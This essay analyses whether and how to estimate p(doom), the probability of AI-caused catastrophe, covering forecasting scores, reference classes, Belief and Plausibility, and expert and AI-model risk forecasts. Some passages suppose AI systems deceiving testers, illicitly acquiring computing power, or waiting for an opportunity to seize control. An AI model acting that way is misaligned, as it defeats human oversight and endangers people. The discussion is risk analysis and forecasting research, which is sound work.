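Estimating a risk by counting past cases requires a reference class, a set of cases that resemble the new one. An insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and can stay in business even if a different set of drivers would change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these bears on whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that no event has a uniquely correct reference class. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the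 euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for geopolitics but think AI extinction is much further from anything on record.

Forecasters can calculate a probability only if they have a theory they can trust. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the only thing Holmes didn't know was which bust held it. The nearest equivalent for AI is to guess how much computation the human brain performs and assume that a machine needs about as much. This method is shaky, and it leaves out loss of control.

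That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's intuition still has to draw on some evidence or theory, even if the forecaster can't explain it. They cite a months-long tournament in which well-informed forecasters gave estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred or more, and the reasons they wrote down were mostly speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

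People who take the risk seriously concede much of this. Grey and Segerie write that there is no standardised method for calculating p(doom). In *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed methods for estimating existential hazards in general. They found no single best method, and complained that people in the field often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

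Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts, and that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, if a government banned the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify, the companies and users harmed by the ban could fairly ask why, and "an expert feels that the risk is 10%" is not a reason they could examine. The objection applies only to public policy, so researchers and private companies remain free to make forecasts.

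### What astronomers have

Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for an asteroid wiping out a civilisation, though nobody has seen that happen either. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer larger ones are, so they can extrapolate to the largest. Researchers can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

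To estimate how often large near-Earth objects hit the Earth, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives a chance of about 4 in a billion per object per year. Multiplying by the roughly 22,800 objects thought to be at least 140 metres across gives 0.000091 impacts a year, or one every 11,000 years. The figure is rough because there were so few simulated hits, but it is only about twice an estimate from 1958, despite decades of new discoveries.

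The contrast is less clear than the essay suggests. A 140-metre object would not end civilisation, and Nugent and colleagues note that researchers can hardly test their models of global effects. Even the impact frequencies are disputed. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) compared records of actual impacts with models for objects over 10 metres. The observed rate on Earth was between 2 and 21 times the modelled rate, depending on the record. Records for the Moon disagreed by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because of the extrapolation from small objects to larger ones. Astronomers can be wrong by a factor of ten, but they know which measurements would help them find the mistake.

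An estimate of extinction risk can be unreliable even when it is based on plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a neat statistical curve, and extended the curve to the whole human race. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, a figure titotal advises against believing. The data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could change the estimate a thousandfold. Past attacks are also a weaker guide to the future than past asteroid impacts, because terrorists change their methods.

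A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) estimate therefore already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent doom, which is partly what a policymaker wants to decide.

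### Two forecasters and a hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no forecasting record could reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. This is their reply to the objection that a government might still trust forecasters with good records when nobody can check the reasoning behind their estimates.

In the essay's example, forecasters F and G answer questions about two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They are graded with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. According to the essay, each must answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F has a 95% chance of the better score.

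A footnote explains the figure. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, G errs only when the true probability is below ε. This is the case for a fraction ε of the questions, and on those questions G's expected loss is also proportional to ε. F's average lead is therefore of order ε². Chance variation in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the lead becomes visible when N is around 1/ε⁴, or 100 million.

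This leaves out the constants. F's average lead is ε²/4, or 0.000025 points per question, and the variance of a single score is about 0.25. The difference between two separate averages then has a variance of 0.5/N, and the lead must be 1.645 standard deviations for a 95% chance of a win:

1.645 × √(0.5/N) = 0.000025, so N ≈ 2 billion.

Under its own assumptions, then, the essay understates its case. But it oddly assumes that each contestant gets different questions, which isn't how real tournaments work. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) splits a contestant's expected squared-error score into a part from the randomness of the events and a part from the contestant's own errors. When everyone answers the same questions, the first part is the same for all.

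Suppose F and G do answer the same questions. On 99% of them they give identical answers and get identical scores, so the luck cancels completely. Only the remaining 1% can separate them. The variance of the difference per question falls to about ε²/4, the same size as the average lead, and

N ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 110,000.

This uses a normal approximation, which is slightly too optimistic because F's rare losses are large. Correcting for this gives about 140,000. If all the questions concern events with true probabilities below 1%, the number falls by another factor of a hundred.

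| What F and G answer | Questions needed (log score) |
|---|---|
| Different questions, constants ignored | 100 million |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion |
| The same questions | 140,000 |
| The same questions, all about events below 1% | 1,400 |

The essay also gives a figure of a trillion for the Brier score, which uses squared errors. That figure falls to roughly 100,000 if both forecasters answer the same questions.

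The essay is therefore wrong to call systematic exaggeration of small risks "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament with 1,400 questions about unlikely events, about seven of which would come true, would be large but feasible. Cruder exaggeration can be detected with fewer questions. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that outcome had only a 5% chance by the forecaster's own figures.

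In practice, the essay's concern still applies to existing records. Aldous took 100 questions as a realistic size for a tournament, and only one in a hundred of F and G's questions has a true probability below 1%. In one of his simulations, with 300 contestants, the contestant most likely to win ranked around 100th in accuracy. Much smaller probabilities are impractical to test, because detecting a forecaster who never goes below one in a million would take about 14 million questions on events rarer than that. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a warning from Tetlock and the risk theorist Nassim Taleb that nobody has worked out how to test probability judgements below 1% in a tournament.

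A more basic problem, independent of the arithmetic, is that those 1,400 questions would have to cover other events, such as coups, epidemics or bank failures, and skill at forecasting these may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction about aliens, however many elections the forecaster has called correctly.

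### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among others who believe it. In the safety community, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has long worried about AI.

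This may well be true, but we can't infer the size of the error from selection, because people persuaded by good arguments would join the same community. There are also pressures toward low estimates. titotal lists normalcy bias, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present, and people who make their living from AI have an obvious reason to think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave out reasons for underestimation because high estimates are the ones being used to justify restrictions.

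titotal describes a mistake that does push estimates up. Asked about a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, a modest friend says that he knows little about volcanoes, that 99% confidence would be arrogant, and that he'll therefore say 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The way a question is worded can have an even larger effect. In one survey of the American public, the median chance of extinction by AI this century was 2% when people answered in percentages. When they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and filled in "1 in X", it was 1 in 30 million.

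Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence that they are accurate, since people copy one another. Narayanan and Kapoor expected later forecasters to anchor on published medians. Language models may now do the same. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median estimate of 10.0%, with far less spread than human experts' estimates, presumably because the models were trained on text in which 10% was already a common answer.

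The essay's argument from scoring is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens suffers an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind should report the higher end. But any forecast above zero avoids the infinite penalty, and for small probabilities, overstating the risk by some factor is penalized more on average than understating it by the same factor. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves the same for the rate of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, saying 1 in 100 adds 0.0067 points to the average penalty, while saying 1 in 10,000 adds 0.0014.

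Narayanan and Kapoor make the point better in a footnote to the essay. A forecaster who is unsure which of several probabilities is right does best by reporting their mean, which can be far above the median. Someone who finds 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% equally plausible has a median of 0.1% and a mean of 2.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by a belief. For decisions, though, 2.2% is the right figure because it gives the correct expected number of deaths.

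### Forecasting without a reference class

Hickman (2024) replied to the essay a few weeks later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman works for Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. Hickman argues that many of the most important risks, such as nuclear escalation, have no clear reference class, but governments have to think about them anyway.

Hickman's main example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. On 28 January 2022 they were at 45%, while President Biden was calling it a "distinct possibility", and on 11 February they jumped to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. Readers could use the numbers to judge how worried to be and when to become more worried, which they can't do with a phrase like Biden's. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for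 geopolitical questions like this one, which have a deadline and an answer.

In another example, this one about AI, Hickman imagines an optimist who puts the existential risk at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. Both agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day would increase their worry. After such an attack, the optimist moves to one in a thousand and the pessimist to 10.2%. Only the optimist was surprised, having given such an attack a 1% chance, while the pessimist had given it 80%.

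The optimist's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it, implies a starting risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the optimist's figure. Anyone who would react so strongly to the attack should have been more worried before it. This mistake arguably supports Hickman, because nobody could have found it if the optimist had only said "negligible" and then "a bit concerning". Stating beliefs as numbers can expose contradictions between them even when nobody can tell whether the beliefs are true.

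Hickman also proposes watching who keeps being surprised by AI progress and trusting them less. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful, provided the milestones matter outside the test. A good record on such forecasts would help in judging Carlsmith's first premise, about whether powerful AI arrives, but would help little in judging whether such systems seek power or how governments respond. Hickman concedes that the details of p(doom)'s distribution matter less than finding the events that would come before a catastrophe.

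### No single correct probability

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not arrive at one correct figure. This goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objection is empirical and who allow that better evidence could one day answer it. In the post's terms, a probability is canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence, end up close to the same value. Asteroid risk qualifies because new observations of orbits move everyone's estimates towards the same value.

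The post contrasts two views of AI. Yudkowsky compares superintelligence to an incoming asteroid. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone now alive will die eventually. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds on one theory over another after seeing evidence are their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the first theory predicted the evidence than the second. If both theories predicted the past few years of AI equally well, the ratio is 1 and nobody has a reason to change their odds.

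Averaging over many theories doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that the pessimistic theories imply a 90% risk and the optimistic ones 1%. Someone whose worldview makes the pessimistic theories look simple and natural might give them 95% of the weight and arrive at a risk of 86%. Someone with the opposite worldview might give them 5% of the weight and arrive at a risk of 5%. New evidence can push the two further apart. If a model finds many unknown security holes, the first person might conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and the second that governments have had the warning they needed.

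The post also argues that "doom" is hard to define. Nobody can confirm in a finite time that a loss of humanity's potential is permanent, because recovery might come later. Any workable test for "doom" must misjudge some futures, and people with different worldviews will choose different tests. This is a real problem for Ord's table and Carlsmith's last premise, but not for Hubinger's figure, which was about all humans being dead within ten years.

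The argument about evidence assumes that the rival theories have predicted everything so far equally well, which the mathematics can't establish. The post's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement intact holds only for theories on which nothing goes wrong until AI crosses some threshold. Someone who instead put the risk at 10% in every decade would have given a thousand safe years a chance of about 1 in 38,000, and ought to give up that theory long before the thousand years were over. Even the threshold theories have implications for what we should see before the threshold, such as whether models deceive their testers.

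The post's remedy relies on this. It asks people who disagree to settle in advance on an event that would precede a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing power, and on whether that event should raise or lower their estimates. Hickman's advice was much the same, so a defender of forecasting and someone who thinks precise figures for doom are an illusion both recommend arguing about warning signs instead. Until people agree on some of those signs, giving a range is more honest than giving a single number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities as one standard way to express ignorance, and Carlsmith's 1% to 40% is already close to such an interval.

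### Who has to prove what

Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that nobody can call the risk small if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor end the essay by calling restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", and Hickman asks by how much. They also imply a number of their own. Lina Khan had called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, and they remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%.

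Scott Alexander had criticized a similar argument by the economist Tyler Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander shows how easily people can choose a reference class to suit themselves. None of about a hundred major inventions has killed off humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But about a dozen times, by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. His own rule, that total uncertainty means 50%, is no better, because applying it separately to extinction by AI, by plague and by war within the same century would give a total of 150% for three outcomes of which at most one can happen.

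Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Price puts the burden on those who would dismiss the danger. No calculation can settle this disagreement, because it is about which mistake is worse and who should bear its consequences.

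However, their rule is hard to apply consistently. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that nobody can measure the probability of some of the most serious harms relevant to Europe's AI law, such as the use of AI to make a biological weapon. Regulators can't wait for a reference class before deciding what to do about them. A government that does nothing also imposes whatever risk there is on its citizens. Coxon complained that private companies were making that decision for everyone.

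The people exposed to the technology and the makers of open models can both ask for reasons, and a bare "10%" gives them nothing to examine. Carlsmith's six premises can be examined one by one, but the probabilities he attached to them are still his own judgement, and a government that used those probabilities would have to defend each one in public.

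## The case that one number hides what matters

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, LessWrong writer Isaac King asks people who worry about AI to give up the term. King does not object to probabilities and wants to slow AI down "before it kills us all". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the risk. King and several other critics, most of them much more frightened of AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, think that people can say something useful about the risk but that a single number leaves out most of that information.

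### One word for several events

King lists several things a p(doom) might refer to: AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds human-level AI, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence. King guesses there are about ten more, and notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us. People may also base their estimates on different facts. One may doubt that language models can reach human level, while another doubts that superintelligence would be hard to control. If they compare only their p(doom)s, they may not notice that they are arguing about separate questions.

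A commenter under the essay illustrates the problem with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Both think humanity will very probably lose control of its future to AI, but neither expects AI to kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice now believes Bob thinks a loss of control is unlikely, when he actually thinks it is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They seriously disagree about whether progress justifies losing control, but their numbers make it look as if they disagree about how likely that loss is.

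Another commenter asks how to account for disasters that AI prevents. In their toy example, AI has a 5% chance of directly causing an avoidable catastrophe and a 15% chance of averting one that people or nature would otherwise have caused. A p(doom) for AI includes only the first figure, but anyone deciding whether to build the technology needs both.

King also complains that numbers make the warning less persuasive, though King calls the whole essay "complete speculation", informed mainly by arguments on Twitter. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI might kill everyone odd, King argues, so hearing the two together makes it easy to dismiss both. King recommends ordinary language for general audiences, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Coxon's resignation post, which spread widely in September 2026, used almost the same words.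 This supports King, although Axios thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" when Hubinger backed it, and Hubinger's reply contained both a plain sentence and a percentage. One of King's readers doubts that plain words avoid the argument about numbers. If someone says that AI is risky, the obvious answer is that every technology is risky and we are still here, and it is hard to reply to that without saying how risky AI is.

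### Christiano's list and Hinton's two answers

Paul Christiano tried to prevent this kind of confusion. People had misinterpreted a few numbers he quoted on a podcast, so on 27 April 2023 he published a list of estimates for different outcomes. Its three main entries (an AI takeover, most humans dying and an irreversibly spoiled future) overlap, but he gave enough detail to divide them into outcomes that don't overlap.

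| Outcome, mostly within ten years of powerful AI | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Something else spoils the future for good, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

Six days later, the *Independent* headline put Christiano's chance of "doom" at 50%, and online tables of p(doom)s still list that figure. It is close to his total of 46%, but in 26 of those 46 percentage points most people are still alive. Fortune's 10 to 20% corresponds roughly to the first row of his list. The ten years start when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so the list gives no probability for any particular calendar year.

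The list came with caveats too long for a headline. Christiano said only one of the estimates, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that one. He said he might give 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, and he asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures".

Geoffrey Hinton has given two numbers for the same event. In June 2024 he said that he personally thought the existential risk was above 50%. He did not usually say so because other people thought it was lower, and after taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew, his figure was 10 to 20%. Newspapers mostly print the lower range, while *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the higher figure as his personal estimate,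 and both quote him fairly. In a more recent BBC interview, which Harford cites, Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

The adjusted figure is probably more useful to someone who can consult only Hinton, since it draws on more people's knowledge, but someone averaging many experts should use the unadjusted figures. Suppose one expert's own impression is 60% and four others each think 5%. The average is 16%. If the first expert reports 16% instead of 60%, a journalist who averages the five published figures gets about 7%, because the four lower opinions have counted twice. People who compile lists of p(doom)s almost never specify which kind of figure they include.

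### Risk depends on what people do

Yudkowsky objects to the use of p(doom), though many people assume that he invented it or at least approves of it. He expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it, and online tables list his figure as above 95%. But in a thread on X, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that after he had spent two decades telling people to stop using parties to trade made-up dates for the arrival of advanced AI, they started trading p(doom)s instead.

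His first objection is that a useful estimate has to be conditional on what people do. Christiano, for example, put the chance that AI built by humans takes over at 15% given the efforts he expected people to make, and at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. Anyone who heard "15%" and decided that the problem didn't need much work would be pushing the risk towards 50%. Low estimates can be especially misleading in this way. In September 2026 the developer of the website 15.ai gave a p(doom) below 1% on the grounds that humanity will always find ways to intervene. That estimate depends on people intervening, but someone who saw only the number could conclude that no one needs to.

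Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. Growiec and Prettner's two people who agreed on about 20% for different reasons were one example, and conditional estimates make the contrast sharper. Suppose one person thinks that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would be 90% likely to end in disaster, that a treaty would cut this to 2.5%, and that there is an 80% chance of a treaty. Her p(doom) is

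0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.20.

Two people can both put the risk at 20% and disagree about whether a treaty would change it. Someone who thinks a treaty would greatly reduce the risk should treat it as a top priority, while someone who thinks the risk is 20% with or without a treaty has no reason to want one as a way to reduce that risk.

Three of Yudkowsky's objections concern the people giving the numbers. He says few of them have practised making calibrated forecasts. He also describes the figures as rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and he doesn't make himself think in those terms because doing so may distort his intuitions. On that scale, the step from 1% to 10% is slightly bigger than the step from 10% to 50%, though the second is a much larger change in percentage points. In practice, he writes, a p(doom) works like "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it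 harder to think calmly about the facts that ought to determine it. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, has declined to give an interviewer a number for a similar reason. Nanda lacked confidence in the answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures made them seem more important than they are.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer reveals a good deal about how someone thinks AI works. Someone who expects advanced AI to need enormous data centres might propose a treaty between the countries that have them, while someone who expects it to run on a few cheap chips may think no policy is enough. One commenter recalls a fruitless argument about "free speech" in which the two sides quickly agreed once they discussed specific rules for social media.

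Other commenters found the question harder to interpret than the one it replaces. It is unclear whose policy is meant, or why one policy should be enough when several partial ones might work. The answer also still depends on a probability, because no policy makes extinction impossible, and Yudkowsky doesn't say whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or less. One commenter compares the question to asking, in 1875, 1920 or 1945, for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. It would have been more sensible to ask which policies best supported peace, and how.

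Conditional probabilities also have problems. The LessWrong post recommends at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall risk. A commenter objects that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the first figure may greatly exaggerate the danger. Christiano had similar doubts about his own 50% estimate. He found it hard to define "no effort", since companies want their products to behave, and called this a serious ambiguity.

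### A high-order bit

Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests "What's your p(doom)?" on his interview show *Doom Debates*, accepts much of this criticism. He says he too would call the term a "dumb meme" if everyone's answer fell between 10% and 90%, because it isn't worth anyone's time to debate whether 30% or 70% is better. But more than a third of his guests either reject the idea of giving a probability or say something like 0.1%, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from this.

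Shapira's example is a debate between Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, and the policy analyst Dean Ball. Tegmark's p(doom) was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and Shapira thought the argument became much clearer once both had said so. He thinks the question yields only about one bit of information, but that it is a "high-order bit". A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests are outside the range and two-thirds inside, learning which group a guest is in gives 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right. The high-order bit of a binary number is its first digit, which affects its size the most.

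This is a good defence of asking the question, at least at the start of a conversation, but a much weaker defence of publishing the answer, because the difference between 10% and 25%, which newspapers treat as news, carries almost none of the information Shapira values. He could get that information by asking only whether the risk is above 10%. He also can't tell from his interviews whether people oppose regulation because their p(doom) is low or give a low p(doom) because they oppose regulation. But he is right that some disagreements are too large for differences in definition to explain. Even Alice and Bob would struggle to get from 0.1% to 90% if they had both said "extinction by 2100".

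### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes splitting the number itself. Lohn starts by distinguishing randomness, such as how a die will land, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the die's faces. Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is epistemic. For instance, an experiment might find that AI models recommend using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Anyone can count that frequency, but it doesn't show how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would defer to a machine.

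Lohn illustrates the proposal with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are then three reasonable answers to slightly different questions about the next roll:

- You can be certain of only one star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Of the sides you have seen, one in three has a star, so you might estimate the probability of a star at 1/3.
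- Only two sides definitely have no star, so a star remains possible to the degree 4/6. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides. If you looked at them, Belief, probability and Plausibility would all be equal.

The idea comes from a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, and works best with indirect evidence. Suppose a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports his guilt to degree 0.8, but it doesn't support his innocence to degree 0.2, because if the witness is unreliable, we have learned nothing. A jury that knew only this would assign his guilt a Belief of 80% and a Plausibility of 100%.

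Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The catastrophe's Belief is C, and its Plausibility is C + I. To convert the three parts back into a probability, Lohn leaves out I and calculates C/(C + N).

Two experts could both have a p(doom) of 25%, one from [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], since 0.001/0.004 is also 0.25. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks there are three chances in four that we will be fine. The second has almost no evidence either way and thinks a catastrophe almost entirely plausible. A government might respond to the first by weighing costs against benefits, and to the second by funding research to reduce the ignorance. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a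 factor of 250 could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

However, the claim that both triplets mean 25% depends on Lohn's formula. Another common method divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which gives C + I/2.

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Lohn's probability | With ignorance divided equally |
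|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |

The last row is awkward for Lohn because the formula turns modest evidence for catastrophe, with none against it, into certainty. Lohn suggests that an expert with this triplet who says "25%" may be stating a Belief and calling it a probability. If so, analysts can't reliably work backwards from the p(doom)s people have already given, and would have to ask everyone again.

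Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their estimates count only as evidence for catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, combined Belief falls to 3% when the analyst counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance, or 4.2% when the analyst discards the conflict and rescales. Lohn admits that the different rules can give strange results and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". People also have much less practice estimating them than estimating probabilities.

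Lohn also recommends a simpler change that may bring most of the benefit. Policymakers can keep asking for a probability, as long as they also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Using the term "Plausibility" is riskier, because an expert who admits to knowing very little will give a very high value, which a headline could easily report as "Expert calls AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible." Lohn notes that such figures could be alarming enough to motivate more aggressive policy. Readers who already mistake a guess for a measurement would very likely misread them.

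### A second label

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a less mathematical way of separating risk from ignorance. It uses one scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A separate scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree about it. In its 2021 report, the panel judged it very likely that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2°C to 5°C. It had high confidence in the lower limit but medium confidence in the upper one, so readers could tell that warming was more likely to exceed this range than to fall short of it.

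Applied to AI, this would turn Hubinger's estimate into something like "more than 10%, low confidence". Readers would know from the second label to expect the figure to change as more is learned. They could also distinguish Hubinger's 10% from an astronomer's 10% for an asteroid on a well-measured orbit.

A confidence label would be less helpful for comparing one p(doom) with another, since nearly all of them would deserve the same label. The IPCC also mostly reserves its likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence, so an AI panel that followed its practice might publish no probability of extinction at all. Many people would hear "low confidence" as "probably false", when it means that the risk could be much higher or much lower than the estimate. An editor short of space could also delete the label, because the sentence would still read well without it.

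### A ladder of smaller losses

Tetlock usually advises forecasters to define an event, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of all humans. But after a smaller disaster, people would still be alive to check the forecast. Three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a project along these lines, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which Tetlock is involved. AIRO collects forecasts from four leading AI models on the probability of many different losses by several deadlines, and publishes the median. The models search the web and update their forecasts every week, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

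Harford describes levels of loss that run from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Either 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage is enough to reach one of these levels. The forecasts for the top level at the launch were as follows.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | Such a catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
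| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

A reporter could accurately quote either "0.5%" or "12%" from the same column. (Harford, writing later, gives the 2050 figure for AI as under 5%, and the weekly updates may explain the difference.) The individual models' forecasts for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to experts in May and June 2026 and reported the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They thought that such an event, if it ever happens, was as likely as not to come by 2035, so we may know within a decade whether they were roughly right about the less severe events. They also made conditional forecasts, as Yudkowsky wants, but the condition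 was the speed of AI progress rather than a policy. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

It is hard to infer the risk of the largest disasters from the risk of the smallest. The experts mostly expected the smaller disasters to come from faulty AI in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. A run of such accidents would show that people deploy AI carelessly, which is relevant to larger risks. But killing a tenth of humanity means killing more than 800 million people, about 16 million times the threshold of 50, and it might have a completely different cause. An AI waiting for a good opportunity to seize control would have strong reason to avoid causing small disasters first, so even a decade without them would be limited reassurance.

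Another doubt is that AI models used as forecasters may repeat what people have written. The models that clustered around 10% in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* were answering an undated survey question, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. AIRO's models may also be doing this to some extent, but they gave answers as different as 0.01% and 12.3% when the questions had deadlines, which is encouraging because it means they weren't just repeating the familiar number. Their conditional forecasts deserve more caution. AI now matches top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists whether it can make conditional forecasts as the first remaining challenge.

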